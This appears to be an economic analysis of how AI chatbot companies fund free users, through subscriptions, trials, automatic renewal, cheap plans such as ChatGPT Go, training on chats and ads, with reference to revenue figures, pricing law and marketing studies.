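OpenAI's results in October and November 2026 are a partial test of customer lock-in, because a company with firmly locked-in customers should not suffer much when rivals release better models. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's run-rate revenue grew from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026), citing a Wall Street Journal report based on anonymous sources, puts it at about $50 billion by the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's plan.

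The Journal's sources mainly blamed the poor reception of OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2. One early tester preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for programming. Competition had been intense all year. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) described the lead passing from OpenAI to Google and then to Anthropic between late 2025 and spring 2026. Google's Neon model came out in late November and Amazon's Ergo in early December, too late to have contributed to the October stall.

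Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, writes that insiders attributed the flat revenue to customers not increasing their spending. Eastmoney (2026), a Chinese financial site, adds in a summary of the Journal's story that spending by both consumers and businesses grew less than OpenAI had expected. The reports do not describe customers leaving in large numbers. This pattern fits modest lock-in, in which customers stay but spend their additional money elsewhere, but it also fits several explanations unrelated to rivals.

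ChatGPT's free version may have become good enough to discourage people from subscribing. Sacra reports that ChatGPT's weekly users rose from 1 billion to 1.2 billion in the two months to 2 November, just as revenue stopped growing. OpenAI may have lost subscribers by ending limits on free text chat in August, though it has published no figures that would show this.

Lower prices may have contributed too. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI cut some prices in the month it launched its GPT-5.6 models. The cuts alone are a weak explanation, since run-rate revenue grew by 50% between the second and third quarters, partly after those cuts.

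How OpenAI calculates the figure may explain part of the stall. According to Landymore, the company adds its income from active subscriptions to a projection of how much customers will use its products, based on recent use. A burst of activity in September would have raised that month's projection and made the following months look flat by comparison.

OpenAI replied that its enterprise run rate had doubled in the third quarter and that its advertising business was "scaling rapidly". The enterprise claim covers the months before the stall, so it doesn't contradict the Journal's account. Because the total did not fall, the episode is better evidence of how hard it is to grow than of how easily customers leave.

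### Training on users' chats

Free users can also be useful to a company without ever paying. Their conversations contain real questions and corrections that show where a model fails, and OpenAI gave user feedback as its reason for releasing ChatGPT free in 2022. The main companies' published policies had these defaults at the end of 2025, and any of them may since have changed:

| Company | Personal accounts | Business accounts |
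|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Trains on chats unless the user turns the setting off | No training by default |
| Google | Uses Gemini chats to improve its models unless an adult user turns activity storage off | No training by default |
| Anthropic | Asks users to choose, with permission already switched on in the notice it showed existing users | No training by default |
| Microsoft | Trains on Copilot chats in most countries unless the user opts out | No training by default |
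| Meta | Trains on chats with Meta AI, with no general setting to refuse in the United States | Varies by product |

None of these companies publishes what the chats are worth. When Anthropic changed its policy in August 2025, it claimed that the data would improve its safety systems and its models' skills, such as programming, but gave no measurements. There are reasons to doubt that free users' data justifies the cost of serving them. The defaults also apply to individual subscribers, so a company without a free tier would still have millions of conversations to learn from. With a billion weekly users, one more person's chats probably add very little. Anthropic also made most of its gains among businesses before the policy change, when it generally did not train on consumer chats.

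In Zou's survey, participants chose between imaginary plans with different prices and privacy terms. Their choices implied that they would pay $2.97 a month to keep their chats out of training and $11.20 to keep human reviewers from reading them. About 60% did not know whether their assistant trained on their chats, so many users give up this privacy without knowing it. The $2.97 is several times the roughly 50 cents a month it cost to serve a free ChatGPT user in 2025, but it measures what users feel they lose, and the company's gain may be much smaller.

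### Word of mouth, employers and investors

A free user may recommend the service to someone who pays. Awan and colleagues asked people how much various reasons had mattered in choosing each assistant. Users of DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, rated word of mouth highest of nine reasons, at 4.02 out of 5. About 93% of those users were on the free plan, so free users can evidently spread a product. The survey doesn't show how many new users each free user brings in, or how many of the newcomers pay. Because the researchers recruited largely on Reddit, it probably overstates the importance of online recommendations.

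Employees who like a free tool may persuade their employer to buy it, but the evidence for this is mixed. In Zou's survey, ChatGPT had by far the most users, but only 7% of them had a plan from work or school, compared with 11% of Claude's users and 20% of Copilot's. OpenAI's share of enterprise spending also fell by almost half while ChatGPT was becoming the most popular chatbot in the world. Popularity with consumers may still have helped OpenAI get meetings with businesses, but it did not stop them from spending more with Anthropic.

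Large user numbers help a company raise money, because investors can imagine charging those users later. In February 2026, OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment and more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in the same statement. Fortune suggested that month that ChatGPT's shrinking market share could complicate OpenAI's plans to go public. By December ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, yet Forlini cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after reducing both the amount and its target valuation.

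### The charge of predatory pricing

*Predatory pricing* means selling below cost to drive out rivals, then raising prices once they have gone. A company that spends billions of dollars running a free service may be accused of it. The low first price in the switching-cost model is different, because the rival stays in the market throughout and limits what the winner can charge later.

The US Supreme Court set out the legal test for predatory pricing in *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco* in 1993. The cigarette maker Liggett, which Brooke Group owned, accused a larger competitor of selling generic cigarettes at a loss to force Liggett to raise its prices. The Court held that a plaintiff must show that the price was below an appropriate measure of the seller's costs and that the seller had a realistic chance of recouping its losses through higher prices later. In a monopolisation case,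 that chance has to amount to a "dangerous probability". The Court found enough evidence of below-cost sales but ruled against Liggett on recoupment. Brown & Williamson had only about 12% of the cigarette market, so it would have needed the other manufacturers to raise prices along with it. The Court reasoned that below-cost pricing without recoupment mostly gives customers cheaper goods.

Free AI might meet the below-cost part of the predatory pricing test. US courts usually look at costs that rise with each extra sale. For a chatbot, that means inference rather than training, and a price of zero is below any inference cost. A company could answer that the free and paid versions are one business. On the earlier estimate, ChatGPT's subscriptions could plausibly have covered the cost of serving its free text users in 2026.

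Recoupment is the harder part to prove. Free users cost OpenAI roughly $3.9 billion in 2025. To recover that within a year from the 60 million or so people who were paying in February 2026, it would have to charge each of them about $5.40 more a month. On a $20 plan, that is close to the 25% increase in Awan and colleagues' survey, where only 44% of ChatGPT subscribers said they would keep their plan after such a rise. If subscribers did as they said, every hundred people on $20 plans would bring in about $1,100 a month instead of $2,000, plus whatever those who moved to a cheaper plan still paid.

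Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make it even harder to recoup early losses by raising prices later. *State of AI* reports that open models such as DeepSeek and Qwen sometimes handled more than 30% of the tokens on OpenRouter. If a dominant chatbot raised its prices sharply, a new company could build a cheaper one on an open model without paying to train its own. Consumers rarely choose models on OpenRouter, so the 30% overstates how much competition open models give ChatGPT today. But recoupment depends on whether a new competitor could appear after a price rise.

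This reply has weaknesses. Open models become outdated, and a company that stops training for lack of money may not be able to catch up. Klemperer also warns that recouping losses is easier in markets with *network effects*, where a product becomes more useful as more people use it, because newcomers struggle to enter. Chatbots have few direct network effects, since one person's use of an assistant doesn't improve it for others unless the company trains on the chats. Small companies are the most vulnerable. Google, Microsoft and Amazon can cover AI losses from their other businesses for years, so OpenAI would find it hard to drive them out, but they could also outlast rivals in a price war they started themselves.

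European Union law is stricter with companies that dominate their market. EU courts presume that a dominant company is abusing its position if it prices below average variable cost, and regulators don't have to prove that it could recoup the losses. They do have to establish dominance, which the courts generally presume at a market share of 50% or more. By one measure, ChatGPT no longer reaches that level. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* reports that ChatGPT's share of global users fell below 50% in March 2026 and was 46.4% by the end of May.

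## How free users are turned into subscribers

A company can recover what it spends on free users without raising prices if enough of them start to pay. About one in twelve of ChatGPT's weekly users pays. To increase the share who pay, AI companies restrict the free version, let people try the paid one, sell cheap plans in between and renew subscriptions automatically. All of these tactics can also drive people away. The best measurements of how often that happens come from older subscription businesses, such as newspapers and television.

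### Limits on messages and uploads

A free user who reaches a limit sees a notice, often in the middle of a task, and can wait or pay. Heavy users see it most often. They tend to value the service most and cost the most to serve, so a limit can bring in subscribers while reducing inference costs.

The user can also open a rival's app. Zoom, for example, ends free video meetings after 40 minutes. Rodríguez expects that if it dropped its free tier, most free users would move to Google Meet rather than pay, because they would lose only their familiarity with Zoom. Chatbot users have somewhat more to lose, but many already use more than one assistant.

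Even so, a company can afford to lose many free users for each subscriber it gains. In the earlier invented example, the text service with a message limit gained 22 cents a month from each free user, and 0.3% of them subscribed each month. If 2% also leave each month, the average free user stays about 43 months and is worth roughly $9.60. A limit that produces one extra subscriber, worth $240, then pays for itself even if it drives away 24 other free users. This calculation leaves out anyone the lost users would have recommended the service to.

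A tight limit may also stop people before they have found a reason to pay. In *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) assume that a user subscribes once their experience of good, ad-free answers passes a threshold. There is some evidence for this. In a 2022 study of a software company's free trials, described in an American Marketing Association overview, people who used the trial more often were more likely to subscribe, but they became less likely to subscribe as they tried a wider variety of the company's products. Showing newcomers every feature at once may therefore make them less likely to subscribe to a chatbot.

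OpenAI has sensibly kept a limit on uploads. At the July price of its small Luna model, reading a 50,000-word report (about 67,000 tokens) would cost 7 cents, about twenty times as much as an ordinary message. People who upload long reports are probably also more likely to use ChatGPT for work, and so to have a reason to pay.

### Smaller and slower models

A company can also move free users to a worse service when they reach a limit, as OpenAI did in early 2026 by switching ChatGPT's free users to a smaller model. They could continue their conversations at a lower cost to OpenAI and compare the two models. But because ChatGPT didn't announce the switch, some users may have thought the whole service had got worse, including the paid version.

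Slower service can also turn free users into subscribers, and the first ChatGPT Plus subscribers paid to avoid it. Making free users wait can save the provider money, because it can run their requests when its chips would otherwise be idle. But newcomers may give up on a slow chatbot and try a faster one.

ChatGPT now reserves its stronger models for Plus and Pro subscribers, which gives people who need better answers a clear reason to pay. This approach fails if the small model that free users get is good enough for most questions. It can also fail if the small model is poor, because people who have never used the stronger model may assume it has the same faults. The old system at least let every free user try a better model.

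### Free trials of the paid version

A trial lets people judge the paid version before subscribing. OpenAI's help pages describe ChatGPT trials that users receive through invitation links. Some of these trials require a payment method. When a trial ends, it becomes a paid subscription unless the user has cancelled.

*Design and Evaluation of Personalized Free Trials* (Yoganarasimhan, Barzegary and Pani, 2020) reports an experiment in which a large software company randomly gave 337,724 new users in six markets a free trial of 7, 14 or 30 days. Giving everyone 7 days produced 5.59% more subscriptions than giving everyone 30, while 14 days made no significant difference. Using a statistical model to choose the length for each user raised the gain only to 6.81%. Students and beginners were more common among the people who responded best to 7 days. The researchers call this group free-riders,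 who may use a longer trial to finish a job without paying.

That company had close to a monopoly, and an extra trial user cost it nothing. An AI company pays for every extra day of a trial, which strengthens the case for short trials. Competition weakens that case, because users can switch to a rival's free chatbot as soon as a short trial ends, and a longer trial gives them more time to build up habits and stored preferences.

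People who join through a trial also tend to be worth less to a company than those who sign up directly. Datta, Foubert and van Heerde (2015) studied 16,512 customers who joined a European digital television provider over ten months, 12,612 of them through a three-month free trial and the rest on a regular contract. By the end of the data, 48% of the trial customers had left, compared with 34% of the others. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated that an average trial customer was worth €101 over three years and a regular customer €245.

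On those figures, a trial has to bring in 2.42 times as many customers as the regular offer. That ratio counts only people who stayed beyond the first three months. Trial customers were more likely to leave before then, so the company would need an even larger multiple of sign-ups. However, the company did not assign its offers at random, so some of the gap may reflect the kind of person who takes a free trial.

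Datta and colleagues also found that a 1% increase in viewing raised a trial customer's value by 0.75%, against 0.17% for a regular customer. The television company could encourage viewing at almost no cost, but an AI company that encourages trial users to do more also increases its inference bill, so it would have to check that the extra subscribers were worth the expense.

### Automatic renewal

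A subscription that renews automatically keeps people who would not have bothered to renew it and people who have forgotten about it. *Automatic Renewal Trials and Rationally Inattentive Customer* (2025) points out that a listener can judge a music service within days, yet trials of 30 or 60 days are common. The paper suggests that companies may use the extra time partly to let people forget.

Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, used payment-card records to estimate how much customer inertia adds to the revenue of ten American subscription services. When a bank replaces a card, the customer usually has to enter the new details to keep a subscription, and so has to decide whether to continue. Cancellations jumped in those months at all ten services. The researchers used the size of the jumps to estimate how long people would have stayed if they had made an active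 choice every month. Inertia raised revenue by an average of 87% if people were forgetting to cancel, and by 120% if they were putting off the trouble of cancelling. The effect ranged from 14% at one service to more than 200% at another.

These estimates cover only people who signed up. Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026), in *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, tested whether automatic renewal also puts people off signing up. In 2018, they showed trial offers to 1.4 million readers of a large European newspaper who had used up their free articles or clicked on a subscriber-only article. The trials lasted two or four weeks and were free or cost €0.99. Some renewed automatically, at €19.99 a month for two months and €34.99 a month after that. Others ended unless the reader renewed.

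During the trial period, 35% fewer readers subscribed when the offer renewed automatically. The renewing offers then produced more paid subscription time for several months because people were slow to cancel, but after about a year the other offers were ahead. Over the whole period, automatic renewal reduced the number of people who ever subscribed by 23%. It brought in about 2.5 cents more revenue per reader who saw an offer, but this difference was no longer statistically significant by month 16.

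A company that looked only at people who took the trial would get a very different impression, because their conversion rate was 1,200% higher with automatic renewal. But more than half of the readers who subscribed through automatic renewal did not open the site in the two weeks after their trial. Miller and colleagues estimate that nearly half of the population is prone to inertia, and that these people have an 85% chance each month of failing to cancel an unwanted subscription. Most of them know this about themselves, so many avoid offers that renew automatically.

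The newspaper is a fairly close match for a chatbot, since readers who were wary of the offer could keep using a limited free version. AI users can do the same, or use a rival's free version, so automatic renewal probably puts off at least as many of them. However, readers learned little from the newspaper trial that they had not already learned from the free articles. People might learn more from a trial of an AI agent that carries out long tasks, because the free version gives them less idea of what the agent can do.

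Forgotten subscriptions are especially profitable for AI companies. In the invented example, the company keeps $12 a month from an active $20 subscriber but the full $20 from one who has forgotten about the plan. The Einav estimates may overstate what an AI company gains from forgotten subscriptions, since a person who uses a chatbot every day is less likely to forget paying for it than someone who signed up to read one article.

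### Cheap entry plans

The main example of a low-priced plan is ChatGPT Go, which costs $8 a month in the United States and ₹399 in India. At launch it offered a higher message limit than the free plan, daily image generation, file uploads and twice the memory, according to 91mobiles' *ChatGPT Go subscription available for free for 12 months in India*. A plan like this can win people who would never pay $20 a month. Once they have saved their payment details, upgrading to a more expensive plan takes less effort.

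A cheap plan can also attract people who would otherwise have paid full price. In the invented example, the company loses $120 on each person who switches from the $20 plan to the $8 plan and gains $120 on each new subscriber, so the cheap plan raises profit only if new subscribers outnumber downgrades.

A small first payment does not seem to lead to larger ones later. In the newspaper experiment, charging €0.99 for the trial instead of offering it free reduced sign-ups by 9% and had no clear effect on later subscriptions.

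Since OpenAI made free text chat unlimited, people who mainly type questions have had little reason to pay for Go. Go subscribers see ads, as free users do, and Gupta (2026) reported in late August in *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers* that OpenAI would introduce them in India too.

### Student offers

Students have little money but can prove they are students, so a company can give them a discount without giving it to professionals. It may hope that they will keep the tool when they start work. OpenAI gave college students in the United States and Canada free ChatGPT Plus in April and May 2025. That April, Google offered American students its $20 AI plan free until the end of the 2026 spring term. It later offered students in India and several other countries a free year.

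The trial-length experiment gives some reason for doubt, because students were more common in the group that responded best to the shortest trial. An offer that ends with the exam season also runs out when many students stop needing it. But the experiment covered subscriptions over two years, and an AI company may be considering a student's whole career. Neither company appears to have published how many students paid once their free access ended.

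### India's free year

India has hundreds of millions of smartphone users, but OpenAI had found it hard to sell subscriptions there, according to Outlook Respawn (2025). In the second half of 2025, three AI companies gave their paid plans away, two of them through the country's largest mobile networks.

| Offer | Opened | Free period | Runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google AI Pro for students | 15 July 2025 | 12 months | July to September 2026 |
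| Perplexity Pro for Airtel customers | 17 July 2025 | 12 months | July 2026 to January 2027 |
| Google AI Pro for Jio customers | 30 October 2025 | 18 months | From late April 2027 |
| ChatGPT Go for anyone in India | 4 November 2025 | 12 months | From 4 November 2026 |

Airtel had about 360 million customers when it began offering Perplexity, an AI search service. Google's free offer went first to Jio customers aged 18 to 25 and then to everyone on the network's unlimited 5G plans. Customers had to stay on such a plan to keep the offer, which gave them a reason not to leave Jio. Nobody's free period under the Jio offer had ended by December 2026, and Google can't learn how many of these customers will pay until spring 2027.

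OpenAI offered a free year of ChatGPT Go directly to customers in India. New users and people on the free plan had to add a payment method to claim it, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT Go now free for one year in India* (2025). People on other paid plans had to cancel and wait for their billing period to end. Those already paying for Go on the web or through Google Play had their next bill moved back by 12 months, according to BestMediaInfo's *Free ChatGPT Go in India* (2025). OpenAI thus gave up nearly ₹4,800, or about $53, from each of these Go subscribers who would have stayed for the year.

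Suppose, as in the invented example, that a Go user costs $2 a month to serve and a free user 50 cents. The free year then costs an extra $18 per person. A subscriber paying ₹399 a month, or about $4.40, leaves $2.40 after serving costs, which is $48 over 20 months. To recover the cost of the free year, the company would need about 38% of the people who took the offer to renew, or closer to 19% if half of them hardly used it. Both figures are far above Rodríguez's benchmark for free tiers, although a trial should exceed that benchmark when the company already has the customer's payment details.

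The first free years of ChatGPT Go ended on 4 November 2026, as Business Today's *Your free ChatGPT Go year may end soon* (2026) had warned the day before. Accounts that people had not cancelled began renewing at ₹399 a month. Three months earlier, OpenAI had removed one of the main reasons to renew when it lifted the limits on free text chat.

Indian customers are also less likely to renew by accident, because the country's central bank requires that they be notified at least 24 hours before an automatic charge. Those who stay subscribed should therefore include fewer people who forgot to cancel than the subscribers Einav and colleagues studied.

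OpenAI was already offering discounts before the year ended. Kanchwala (2026), in *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99*, reported in August that some subscribers who tried to cancel could keep Go for three months at ₹99 a month, a quarter of the normal price. The offer could appear after they gave price as their reason and Gemini as their alternative in a survey. This lets OpenAI cut the price only for people who are about to leave, but others may learn to start cancelling whenever they want a discount.

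Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026) was still explaining the renewal prices on 1 December. None of the three companies appears to have published how many people renewed, or how many kept using the service without paying. OpenAI's total revenue would not reveal the number of renewals either, because ten million renewals at ₹399 a month would add about $530 million a year, roughly 1% of the company's run-rate revenue in November. It is unclear whether OpenAI counted people on a free year of Go as subscribers. If it did, ChatGPT's paying share in 2026 was lower than the published figures suggest.

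Google and Perplexity have a harder task in turning free users into subscribers. At 2025 prices, Google AI Pro cost ₹1,950 a month in India, almost five times as much as ChatGPT Go, and Perplexity Pro cost about ₹17,000 a year. Their free users have had longer or fuller access to an expensive product, but they have to go from paying nothing to paying much more than Go subscribers do.

### Rules on cancelling

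The United States has no general federal rule that cancelling must be as easy as signing up. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted one in October 2024, but an appeals court struck it down in July 2025, days before its main parts were due to take effect. The court found that the agency had skipped a required analysis of the rule's costs and benefits. The FTC began work on a replacement in early 2026.

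The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 still applies to online trials that renew automatically. The seller must disclose the terms clearly before taking payment details, obtain the customer's informed consent and provide a simple way to stop the charges. The FTC enforces the law, and in September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the agency's claims that the company had enrolled people in Prime without proper consent and made it hard to cancel.

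Some states go further, including California, which requires companies to send a reminder 3 to 21 days before the end of any free trial longer than 31 days. That would include a free year for students. A company may offer a discount to someone cancelling online, but it must show a button to complete the cancellation at the same time. An offer like OpenAI's ₹99 deal would be legal in California with such a button, but not if the customer had to finish a survey before cancelling.

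In the European Union, people who buy a service online generally have 14 days to withdraw from the contract. In October 2023, in a case about the tutoring website Sofatutor, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that for free trials the 14 days run once, from the start of the trial, provided that the company made clear that the trial would become a paid subscription. If it did not, the customer gets another 14 days when the payments begin. A customer on a properly explained one-year trial therefore loses the right to withdraw more than eleven months before the first charge.

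Since June 2026, companies selling online in the EU have also had to provide a withdrawal function on their website or app. The function covers the 14-day withdrawal period, and national law largely determines how people cancel after that. Germany has required an online cancellation button since 2022, and France introduced a similar rule in 2023.

Neither US federal law nor EU-wide law requires companies to periodically ask subscribers whether they want to continue. Einav and colleagues estimate that an active choice every six months would remove 45% to 48% of the extra revenue that companies earn from subscribers' inertia.

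## Advertising as another way to pay for free use

Most free users never subscribe, however carefully a company sets its limits and trials, but ads let the company earn something from them. In the break-even formula, a user with no chance of subscribing is still profitable if the ads they see bring in more than their answers cost.

Ads also change how much a company wants free users to use its product. A company without ads loses the most money on heavy users who will never subscribe, but ads give it a chance to earn money from each question they ask. The extra questions are worth having if the ads bring in more than the answers cost.

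At OpenAI's July 2026 prices for developers, a thousand typical messages on its small Luna model cost about $3.40. If one answer in five carried an ad, advertisers would have to pay $17 per thousand ads to cover that, or $85 on the stronger Sol model, which cost five times as much. Unlimited free chat paid for by ads is therefore much easier to offer on a small model.

However, ads may drive people to a rival, or spoil the free version for someone who would soon have subscribed.

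### Choosing which answers carry ads

Zhang and colleagues built a mathematical model of this choice in March 2026. In the model, the company answers each free user's question with or without an ad. The user then reads the answer or goes elsewhere, for example to another chatbot. The company earns ad revenue if the user reads an answer with an ad, and nothing if they read one without. Both kinds of answer cost the same to generate.

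The choice also affects what the user does later. Each ad-free answer adds to their good experience of the service, which makes them more likely to stay. Once that experience passes a threshold, they subscribe and, in the basic version of the model, keep paying forever. Answers with ads add to their ad exposure, which makes them more likely to leave for good.

The company makes the most money if it shows an ad only when

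*P* × *R* ≥ *β* × (*W*<sub>free</sub> − *W*<sub>ad</sub>)

*P* is the chance that the user reads the answer with the ad, and *R* is what the ad earns if they do. *W*<sub>free</sub> and *W*<sub>ad</sub> are what the user will be worth to the company in future after an answer without an ad and after one with an ad. *β* is a number below 1 that makes later money count for less. The left side is what the company expects to earn from the ad now, and the right side is the future value it loses by showing the ad. The cost of producing the answer is left out because it is the same with or without the ad.

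As an invented example, suppose a user will be worth $1.00 after an ad-free answer and $0.97 after an answer with an ad, and *β* is 0.95. Showing the ad costs the company about 2.9 cents in future value. If the user asks which running shoes to buy and an ad would earn 4 cents on average, the company should show it. If the user asks for help with physics homework and an ad would earn half a cent, it shouldn't. For a user who dislikes ads more and would be worth only $0.94 after seeing one, the cost rises to 5.7 cents, and the company shouldn't show an ad even for the shoe question.

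The best policy is therefore a cutoff. Zhang and colleagues worked out how it moves:

- **Ad revenue:** The more an ad would earn, the more answers should carry one.
- **Cost of free answers:** For users who are close to subscribing, a higher cost favours ad-free answers, because the company gains more by moving them out of the free version.
- **Cost of serving subscribers:** A higher cost favours ads, because a new subscriber is worth less.
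- **Subscription price:** A higher price favours ad-free answers for users close to subscribing, provided that they would still subscribe at that price.
- **Competition:** Better rivals favour ad-free answers. Users leave more easily, so ads earn less, whereas subscribers in the model stay whatever rivals do.

The competition result depends on the assumption that the long-run advantage of ad-free answers doesn't shrink as rivals improve. It could easily shrink, because a company that gives someone months of ad-free answers gains nothing if a rival wins that person over just before they subscribe.

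### Simulations of ad-heavy services

Zhang and colleagues then simulated a service with several hundred users over 20 rounds of questions. They compared the best policy with three others: always showing ads, never showing them, and planning only one round ahead. Always showing ads earned the most at the start but lost users and slowed subscriptions. Switching to ad-free answers later did not make up for the damage.

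They repeated the comparison in eight market conditions, and always showing ads earned less than never showing them in all eight. In the condition where ads were most profitable, always showing them earned 1.83 in the model's own units, never showing them earned 2.34, and the best policy earned 3.85. The table gives the share of free users who got ad-free answers under the best policy.

| Condition | Expected effect of a higher level | Ad-free share, low level | Ad-free share, high level |
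|---|---|---|---|
| Users' dislike of ads | More ad-free answers | 87% | 92% |
| Revenue from each ad | Fewer ad-free answers | 92% | 87% |
| Cost of free answers | More, for users close to subscribing | 93% | 64% |
| Competition | More ad-free answers | 86% | 84% |

Two of the four rows don't match the theory. Competition made almost no difference, and a higher cost of free answers had a large effect in the opposite direction. The cost result is reversed because the simulations, unlike the theory, count that cost only for ad-free answers, so always showing ads earned exactly the same at both cost levels. That assumption might suit a search engine choosing between an expensive AI answer and an ordinary page of results with ads. But a chatbot answer costs the same to generate with or without an ad below it, so the 64% is weak evidence about ChatGPT.

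The simulated users also subscribe far more readily than real ones. Under the best policy, 43% to 95% of them had subscribed by the end of the 20 rounds, whereas about 8% of ChatGPT's weekly users pay, many after years of use. In the model, ad-free answers make money mainly by producing subscribers, so the simulations must overstate the case against ads by a wide margin.

The assumption that subscribers never cancel has a similar effect. With *β* at 0.95, a subscriber who never cancels is worth 20 rounds of payments. If 5% of subscribers cancelled in each round, a subscriber would be worth about 10, plus whatever they brought in after returning to the free version. Zhang and colleagues show in an appendix that the best policy is still a cutoff when subscribers can cancel. But subscribers are then worth less, so more answers should carry ads.

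It is also unclear whether ads make people more or less likely to subscribe. In the main model, ads make subscribing more likely because paying removes them. In a variant in the appendix, they make it less likely. Only a company that compared similar users with and without ads could settle the question, and OpenAI has not published such a comparison.

### Would people choose a plan with ads?

Rosendo-Rios and Shukla (2026), in *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms*, ran four online experiments with 1,063 people in the United States and Britain. They drew on the *compromise effect*, people's tendency to pick something in between when offered two extremes. They reasoned that a plan with ads might be such a middle option between a limited free plan and a $20 subscription.

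In the first experiment, 306 Americans imagined that ChatGPT was introducing new plans and picked one. Some could choose only the free plan or the subscription. The others could also choose a second free plan, which showed ads at regular intervals and gave them the latest model, while the ordinary free plan had an older one.

| Plan chosen | Two plans offered | Three plans offered |
|---|---|---|
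| Free, older model | 66% | 18% |
| Ads, latest model | not offered | 70% |
| $20 subscription | 34% | 12% |

The plan with ads drew people from both the free plan and the subscription. Of the 33 people who already paid for an AI service and saw all three plans, 18 chose the one with ads. Among people who didn't yet pay, 20% chose the subscription when offered two plans and 7% when offered three. A company that made this offer would earn ad revenue from many free users but lose some of its subscribers and most of the people who were about to subscribe.

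Many people may have chosen the plan with ads because it offered the newest model at no charge and they thought it was the best deal. The compromise effect may have had little to do with their choice, but the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

A second experiment, with 302 Americans, added a $10 plan with ads and asked people to rate each plan instead of choosing one. Existing subscribers now preferred the ad-free subscription, giving it an average score of 72, against about 40 for each plan with ads. Rosendo-Rios and Shukla conclude that offering two plans with ads protects subscriptions. But they had also made the free plan with ads worse, showing an ad after every search and removing access to new features, so the extra plan may not explain the change. Free users rated the free plan with ads about the same as the ordinary free plan (54.5 against 53.3). They gave the $10 plan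 with ads the lowest score, 33.9, which is a poor sign for ChatGPT Go, since Go also combines a fee with ads.

The other two experiments tested the ads themselves on British participants. Whether an ad was text, a picture or a video made no difference, but the "video" was a still image. When unskippable videos delayed the search results, people found the search slightly more engaging with 30-second videos than with 6-second ones. When the videos played before or after all the searches, people preferred the 6-second ones. ChatGPT's ads appear below an answer the user already has, so neither result easily applies to them.

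All the choices were hypothetical, so accepting ads had no consequences, and nobody saw the ads for more than a few minutes.

### Ads in ChatGPT

OpenAI's test began on 9 February 2026 with adults in the United States on the Free and Go plans. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company picks an ad by matching what advertisers submit with the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and past responses to ads. Someone looking up recipes might see an ad for a grocery delivery service. Users it knows or believes to be under 18 see no ads, and none appear near topics such as health or politics. OpenAI decides question by question whether to show an ad, as in the model, but it gives sensitivity and relevance as its reasons, not the user's future value.

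OpenAI lets free users refuse ads, but they get fewer messages a day if they do. A free user who sees no ads brings in no money unless they subscribe later, so OpenAI limits the cost of serving them. The company's announcement offers no such choice to Go subscribers. To avoid ads, they have to move up to Plus, or move down to Free and refuse ads there.

On 6 August, OpenAI announced unlimited text chats, made the small GPT-5.6 Luna model the default for Free and Go, and gave free users a button that makes the model think for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026) notes that unlimited chats are still subject to "abuse guardrails", so OpenAI can presumably stop extreme use.

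OpenAI did not mention ads in that announcement, but on 11 August, in the week the limits were due to end, it launched ads in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. The two changes fit together because a message limit saves money on users who bring in nothing, but also stops users who see ads from seeing more of them. Once ads cover enough of the cost of a Luna answer, the limit starts to cost the company revenue. Removing the limit also removes a reason for people to subscribe.

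Until August, free users who refused ads got a lower limit than those who accepted them. After that, users who accepted ads had no limit, so refusing ads meant giving up more. TechRadar's *I chose ChatGPT’s ad-free option so you don’t have to*, published on 14 August, reported that people who went ad-free had to accept lower usage limits and might lose some features, and called OpenAI evasive about the details.

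Whether free users ended up better off is disputed. In OpenAI's tests on financial, medical and legal questions, Luna gave answers with at least one factual error about 62% less often than the earlier model, GPT-5.5 Instant. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* accepts that the free version improved, but objects that free users have lost all access to OpenAI's strongest reasoning models. It argues that many of them don't realise this because they assume everyone gets the same ChatGPT.

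### How much the ads bring in

OpenAI's ad business grew quickly in its first ten months. The company has given only run rates, so the monthly amounts in the last column are rough. They are averages over all of ChatGPT's weekly users, including those who saw no ads.

| Date in 2026 | Ad run rate | Per weekly user per month |
|---|---|---|
| March | $100 million | 1 cent |
| 31 August | $1 billion | 8 cents |
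| November, before the holiday sales | $2 billion | 14 cents |
| Cyber Monday, 30 November | $3 billion | 21 cents |

EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate* gives the March figure, and OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) gives the August one. The last two come from remarks by Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, at an industry event, reported in EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

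The $3 billion figure is ad revenue from Cyber Monday, one of the busiest shopping days of the year, multiplied over a full year. Ads brought in about $8 million that day, compared with about $5.5 million a day earlier in the month. AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Hit A $1 Billion Run Rate* had already warned in the summer that run rates are not much use when revenue is seasonal. The $2 billion figure is the better guide to the size of the business.

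At 14 cents a month, ads covered about a quarter to just over a third of the roughly 39 to 54 cents that a free user cost OpenAI each month in 2025. The comparison is loose because ads were available in more than 40 countries by August but not everywhere, so users who saw them brought in more than 14 cents. The cost per user has also changed since 2025, as a cheaper model lowered it and unlimited chats raised it. On these figures, ads didn't yet pay for the average free user, but they had gone from nothing to a substantial share of the cost in under a year.

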